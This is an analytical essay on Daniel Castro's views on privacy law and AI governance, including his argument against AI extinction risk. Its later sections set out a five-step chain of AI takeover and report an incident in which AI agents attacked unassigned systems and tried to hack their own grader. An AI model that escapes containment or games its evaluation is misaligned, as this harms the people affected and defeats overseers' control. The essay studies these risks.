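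Castro has long opposed the GDPR. In *Maintaining a Light-Touch Approach to Data Protection in the United States*, Johnson and Castro (2022) cited a finding by the Center that the GDPR hurt European businesses in its first year without raising users' trust. The finding is ITIF's own, and one year is a short time in which to judge a law. His better argument is that the EU wrote the GDPR partly to replace differing national laws, so American states that copy it one at a time recreate the problem it was meant to solve.

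### The trillion-dollar patchwork

*The Looming Cost* estimates that 50 separate state laws would cost businesses outside each state more than $1 trillion over ten years. Castro and his co-authors counted the privacy restrictions that each state had passed and compared them with business profits (strictly, output minus purchases and pay) from 2003 to 2021. Each additional restriction went with 0.39% lower profits. They credited California's privacy law with ten restrictions, which gives its cost within the state:

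10 × 0.39% × $1.19 trillion in profits = about $46 billion a year

They then imagined every state passing a law within 15 years, with ten restrictions in the strictest states, four in the middle group and two in the rest. A state's law also costs businesses elsewhere, in proportion to its share of the country's retail, finance and advertising. These out-of-state costs come to $97.5 billion a year in the first five years and $107.5 billion in the next five:

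(5 × $97.5 billion) + (5 × $107.5 billion) = $1.025 trillion

The total depends on the assumption that every state's rule adds its full cost, even when it repeats another state's. On that assumption, businesses in Texas would pay $5.3 billion a year for two Texas restrictions and another $10 billion for other states' laws, as if they had to meet nearly four more restrictions from scratch. But a company that has built a tool for deleting Californians' data can reuse most of that tool to delete Texans' data.

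The state laws are also much alike. The Future of Privacy Forum says the 21 laws have generally converged on a common framework, and Johnson (2026), writing for ITIF itself, found more agreement among them than disagreement. Castro and colleagues anticipated this objection and said that even small differences mean paying lawyers and engineers. That's true, but complying with a small difference costs less than complying with a whole new rule.

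ITIF's press release *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) compared the patchwork with a single federal law. The model's figures show a saving only if the federal law contains few restrictions. If every state had California's ten restrictions and there were no out-of-state costs, the bill would be about $310 billion a year, against $239 billion for the complete patchwork. A federal law would have to contain fewer than about eight restrictions to save anything, and only about four to save $1 trillion.

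The 0.39% figure is also shaky. California's law took effect only in 2020, and the model doesn't control for lasting differences between states other than the size of their economies. The statistical margin of error alone gives the trillion-dollar estimate a range of roughly $430 billion to $1.6 trillion. The paper cites as support a 2019 assessment for California's attorney general, which it reads as putting the cost at $55 billion a year, close to its own $46 billion. But the $55 billion was the one-time cost of initial compliance.

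The study assigns no value to any benefit of privacy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the study's trillion-dollar figure in *It's Time to Get Serious About National Data Privacy Legislation* (2022), published the same week.

### Harms that nobody prices

Illinois lets people sue companies that take fingerprints or face scans without written consent. Castro and colleagues treated the law's results as a warning. Facebook paid $650 million over photo tagging, Walmart paid $10 million in a case with no actual injury, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI left the state. In *America needs a strong privacy law. The SECURE Data Act isn't it*, Fitzgerald (2026), deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, counts Clearview as a success because a lawsuit made it stop selling its face-search system to private companies. A model that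 measures only profits would include Clearview's lost sales but omit any benefit to the people whose faces were in that system.

Open Technology Institute and EPIC's *On Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data-Driven Economy* (2026) explains why such gains go uncounted. People can't foresee how companies will combine or resell their data, so their willingness to share it doesn't show that they consider the loss trivial. One person's data can also reveal facts about others who never consented. The harms are spread thinly, as fraud risk, hours spent cleaning up after fraud, and opinions people keep to themselves, so they are harder to add up than a company's revenue. The two groups don't offer a total, and some harms on their list, such as thwarted expectations, would be very hard to price, but leaving out all the harms amounts to valuing them at zero.

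### Should the states keep their laws?

Fitzgerald also objects that the SECURE Data Act would remove state protections. The bill would let companies collect data for any purpose they disclose in a privacy policy, whereas Maryland limits them to the data their product requires. Twelve states, with more than 80 million people, require websites to obey a browser setting that opts users out of tracking and data sales on all sites at once. The bill would replace that requirement with a government report, due in three years, on whether such a setting is feasible.

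The bill overrides any state law that "relates to" its provisions. Fitzgerald thinks this would invalidate the breach-notification and intimate-image laws of all 50 states. If so, Castro has endorsed a bill that would override the image laws he asked states to extend in 2023. Courts might not read the clause that broadly, since the Supreme Court has said that such clauses may not cover laws with only a remote connection to the subject. Congress could avoid the question with narrower wording.

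In *The SECURE Data Act is Not a Serious Piece of Privacy Legislation*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, as the federal medical privacy law does. ITIF's *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act's Merits and Political Appeal* (2026) replies that the bill borrows heavily from state laws, and that stronger-sounding rules don't necessarily work better. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, on his TeachPrivacy blog, agrees that the state laws have disappointed, but says the bill follows the weakest of them. A federal minimum would give up much of the uniformity Castro wants, but it would let states keep experimenting, as they did with the browser setting that Congress now proposes to study.

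### Personalised prices

Castro's latest privacy dispute is over companies' use of personal data to set prices for individual customers. In *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), published on 19 August, the FTC warned that retailers risk misleading customers if they falsely imply that everyone pays the same price. According to ITIF's summary of his September reply, Castro said the agency should pursue violations of existing law and leave legitimate personalised pricing alone. He said any broader duty to disclose should come from Congress, after it has weighed the costs and benefits. Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey have gone further and banned personalised pricing, according to IAPP's *FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing tools*.

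The Center for Data Innovation argues that uniform prices shut out poorer buyers and that targeted discounts could bring them in. Economists give this mixed support. CCIA, a technology trade association, cites a 2024 paper by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who find that personalised pricing by competing firms benefits consumers when nearly everyone already buys the product. They also find that it harms consumers when many people don't buy, which is the situation the Center describes. Some poorer buyers could still gain in that situation, even if consumers as a group lose.

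Castro has a good point that Congress, not an agency, should create a broad new duty. But competition protects shoppers only if they can compare prices, and a shopper who doesn't know a price is personalized has no reason to check what others pay.

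## How does he want AI governed, and how does he answer warnings of catastrophe?

Castro wants governments to permit AI by default, hold the businesses that deploy it responsible for harm, and stop states from regulating how companies build it. He opposes slowing AI development and says that warnings of human extinction lack evidence. His rules suit ordinary uses of AI such as lending and hiring, but they don't fully cover dangers that come from the model itself. He is right that nobody has measured the chance of extinction, but the lack of a measurement is no reason to think the chance is small.

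### Two principles and an exception

Castro set out his approach with Michael McLaughlin in ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They define the precautionary principle as the idea that government should limit the use of a technology that might harm the public until its proponents show that it won't. They prefer the innovation principle, which assumes that most innovations help society and pose "modest and not irreversible risks". They want government to encourage such innovations, and to regulate only where the likely harm is more than minor and markets, courts and existing laws won't deal with it.

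The report criticises 11 policies in three classes:

- bans, such as proposals to outlaw autonomous weapons or government use of facial recognition
- approval in advance, such as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's proposed national board to license major algorithms
- strict rules that operators must satisfy before they can use AI

Castro and McLaughlin say such policies slow innovation, discourage people from adopting AI and make a country less competitive. A ban on autonomous weapons, for example, would slow research that also has civilian uses. Their best evidence comes from genetically modified crops, which some countries banned despite a scientific consensus that they are safe. Research cited in the report suggests that delays in approving these crops led to thousands of deaths in Africa.

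Blocking a good technology is one of two mistakes a regulator can make. The other is admitting a harmful one. Suppose *p* is the chance that a technology is harmful, *H* is the loss if government admits it and it proves harmful, and *B* is the benefit lost if government blocks it and it would have been good. Blocking costs less on average when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If the two losses are equal, government should block the technology only when harm is more likely than not. If *H* is 99 times *B*, any chance of harm above 1% justifies blocking it. If the early harms are small, government can also allow a technology and correct problems as they appear, as Castro usually prefers. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes the related argument that weighing costs and benefits can sometimes favour precaution about AI.

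Castro and McLaughlin accept this reasoning for nuclear power, where they say precaution "makes sense" because a mistake could be catastrophic. Their dispute with people who fear advanced AI is therefore about whether its risks are more like those of nuclear power or those of delivery robots. In 2019 they called Elon Musk, who wanted regulation before any disaster, "completely wrong", and quoted the AI researcher Pedro Domingos as saying there was "no chance" of a robot takeover.

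### Ten principles for regulators

Castro (2023), in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, gave legislators more practical advice. In half of the principles, he asks them to treat AI like anything else. He says they should hold it to the same standard as a human doing the same job, enforce existing laws against it, write rules for particular sectors, define AI narrowly, and address a whole problem, such as biased hiring, instead of only the part that involves AI. The other five principles would apply to most regulation. He advises legislators to judge results instead of methods, make sure the benefits exceed the costs, find the cheapest way to reach the goal, treat all firms equally, and consult experts.

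In lending, for instance, Castro would require a bank to check that its credit model predicts risk accurately for every legally protected group, but he wouldn't require the bank to train the model on diverse data. The rule is sensible because a bank makes thousands of loans and a regulator can compare the results.

Rare disasters are much harder to regulate by their results. If the first failure could be catastrophic, a regulator has to examine the company's methods beforehand, including how it tests and contains its models. Rules for separate sectors have a similar weakness. A banking regulator can supervise a credit model, but a general-purpose model that can break into computers doesn't belong to any one sector.

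### Who should pay for harm?

In his 2023 Senate statement, Castro proposed a liability regime based on "algorithmic accountability". Operators, the businesses that deploy AI systems, would have to be able to verify that their systems work as intended and to find and correct harmful outcomes. Courts and regulators would ask whether operators took reasonable steps against foreseeable risks, and would punish negligence more severely than honest error. Castro would focus liability on operators instead of the developers of the underlying models, because developers can't foresee every use.

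Suppose a hospital builds a diagnostic chatbot on a model it rents from an AI company. Under Castro's rule, the hospital would be responsible for bad advice it should have caught. That gives it a reason to test the chatbot, but it can't inspect the model's training data or retrain the model. A flaw in the model would affect every hospital that rents it, and only the developer could fix it for all of them.

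Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* makes this objection more generally. Many harms begin with choices made during development, and state law has long held manufacturers liable for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. Castro himself says liability makes businesses bear the cost of the harm they cause, which is a reason to hold both developers and operators responsible for what each could have prevented. His rule would still reach some developers, because they also operate their own systems. OpenAI, for example, makes the model behind ChatGPT and runs the service, so it would be liable as an operator.

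Castro also asked Congress to amend Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what other people post, to cover content that AI generates from information supplied by others. He wanted this because a search engine that answers questions with AI does much the same job as one that shows excerpts. But an AI answer, unlike an excerpt of someone else's statement, can combine accurate sources into a false accusation that nobody made. His amendment might protect the company from lawsuits over that too.

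### Should Congress override state AI laws?

Castro says states should regulate how people use AI, for example in schools and policing, but not how companies develop it. *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (Castro, 2025) compares this to cycling, where states may require helmets but don't design bicycles. In his most persuasive example, about political speech, one state requires chatbots to avoid bias as it defines the term and another forbids answers it considers "woke", so a company may be unable to obey both with the same model.

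On 20 March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress for much of what Castro wanted. States would lose the power to regulate AI development or to penalise developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. States would keep their general laws against fraud and other harms, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. In *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy*, Castro (2026) praised the plan for "targeting policy to real harms".

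Federal agencies already regulate bicycles, aircraft and food labels, which weakens his comparisons between them and AI. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, sets safety standards for bicycles. In its framework, the White House advises Congress not to create a new body to write rules for AI, and Just Security notes that the framework includes no safety evaluation of the most advanced models before release. Under the framework, states would give up their rules on AI development and get little in return.

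Castro replies that existing laws cover most harms from AI. But according to Just Security, AI companies facing lawsuits argue that product-liability law doesn't apply to chatbots because they are services, and that the companies owe no duty of care to users who turn to chatbots for therapy. Castro could meet this objection without abandoning his principles by supporting a law that makes sellers liable for defects in any software, whether or not it uses AI.

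He also argues that preemption would force everyone to negotiate in Congress, because campaigners could no longer go to the friendliest state. But it would remove much of the industry's reason to negotiate, since companies now have to offer something in exchange for relief from state laws. In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium that would have replaced targeted state AI rules "with nothing", in the words of LawAI, a legal research group. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

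Castro's other main argument is that conflicting state rules would let China take the lead in AI. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the security risks of AI call for stronger regulation, and that countries don't make themselves safer by stripping away safeguards to win a race. Neither argument shows how much a particular state law would slow American companies. That depends on what the law requires, since publishing safety tests costs far less than redesigning a model.

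Supporters of preemption have since tried a narrower bill. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft from June that would override only state laws on AI development, and only for three years. EPIC, the privacy group that also opposes the SECURE Data Act, was still fighting preemption in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

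### Five steps to extinction

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, agreed with him. Fortune (2026) quotes his estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), though he considered current risks low.

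Castro answered on 16 September in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, saying there was "no empirical basis" for such a number because no AI has ever set out to exterminate humanity and no model converts today's capabilities into a probability of extinction. He is right that Hubinger's figure is a judgement, not a measurement. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more, and such a wide range makes it doubtful that there is a reliable method behind them.

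Castro then argued that extinction depends on a long chain of assumptions:

1. An AI system becomes vastly more capable.
2. It acquires goals that conflict with human interests.
3. It gains enough autonomy and resources to act on them.
4. People fail to detect or contain it.
5. It overcomes the remaining technical, institutional and physical obstacles.

He doesn't assign probabilities to the steps. Some invented ones show how little the length of the chain settles. If the steps are independent and equally likely, the chance of all five is:

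| Chance of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 59% |

Hubinger's 10% corresponds to a probability of about 0.63 for each step, so someone could think each step only somewhat more likely than not and still arrive at his figure.

The steps probably aren't independent either. A vastly more capable system would also be better at obtaining resources, hiding its behaviour and getting round obstacles. If the first step has a 60% chance and each later step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all of them happening rises to 39%. Linked failures occurred at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, when one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators at once. An early scare could also make the later steps harder, if it led governments to impose controls.

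The lack of a historical record doesn't support a low estimate any more than a high one. Castro gives no estimate of his own, but a government that decides the danger is too unlikely to justify slowing down has also judged its probability.

His two historical comparisons don't help his case much. One is to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists could answer that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the planet. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI more capable than humans. The other is to the fear of "grey goo", tiny self-replicating machines that consume everything. Nobody has built such machines, so that warning remains untested.

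### Incidents outside the test environment

Castro acknowledged that researchers had demonstrated parts of the chain "in controlled settings", but said there was little evidence that the whole sequence would happen in the real world. His point about the whole sequence is fair, but his description of the evidence for its parts was already out of date. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described a more serious case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that Castro's article cites. Amodei says a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading their work. He calls this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after the AI developer and a company that hosts AI models. It hurt no one and did little economic damage.

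Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The swarm is small-scale evidence for the middle of Castro's chain, because the agents pursued targets that nobody had given them, but it doesn't show that an AI could defeat a determined human response. The swarm also exposes a gap in Castro's liability rule, since a model that causes harm during testing may not yet have an operator other than its developer.

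Security specialists Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic. Castro could accept most of that advice, since he also wants more testing, monitoring and accountability.

### The case for slowing down

Amodei says he changed his mind about the pace of AI because of the swarm and because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offers no calculation for this forecast.

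Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

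Others in the industry hold views similar to Amodei's. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, according to Fortune (2026).

Castro's best reply is that better AI can also make AI safer. It can search for weaknesses in software, test safeguards and help researchers see how models work, so holding back AI's capabilities might also hold back those tools. Amodei agrees that AI will be among the best defences against dangerous AI. They disagree about whether new models will help defenders before they create dangers that defenders can't handle. Castro also points out that household robots and self-driving cars still have limited abilities, but this matters less because Amodei's main example is an attack by software.

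The two men also agree that a ban would be wrong. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, and Castro called it "a profound mistake" in a statement for ITIF (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI and is not a fixed chance, so he wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and that limit how fast AI can improve itself.

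Amodei has a commercial interest in how Congress regulates his competitors. Castro is arguing here against the chief executive of one of ITIF's donors, Anthropic, though other donors could gain from faster growth.

### His agenda for Congress

In *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, published by the Center for Data Innovation on 16 November 2026, Castro urged moderates in both parties to resist an alliance of left-wing and right-wing populists who want to restrain AI companies. He supports more federal money for AI safety research and backs the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He also wants data centres to pay their fair share of electricity costs and meet environmental standards. Most of his agenda is about spreading AI through health care, education, transport and manufacturing.

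Some of this is a real change since 2019, when he and McLaughlin treated talk of an AI catastrophe as nonsense. He now calls potentially catastrophic risks a reason for research and supports a federal centre with "Super Intelligence" in its name. ITIF (2025) also reported in December that he supports incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems, whereas the 2019 report criticised a proposed board that would audit and license algorithms.

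But research funding doesn't oblige a company to delay a dangerous model, and NIST develops standards and measurements but doesn't license products. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any stricter law might also face a presidential veto. Castro still expects people who want to restrict AI development to produce the evidence, while Amodei wants companies to take the time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm that they are.
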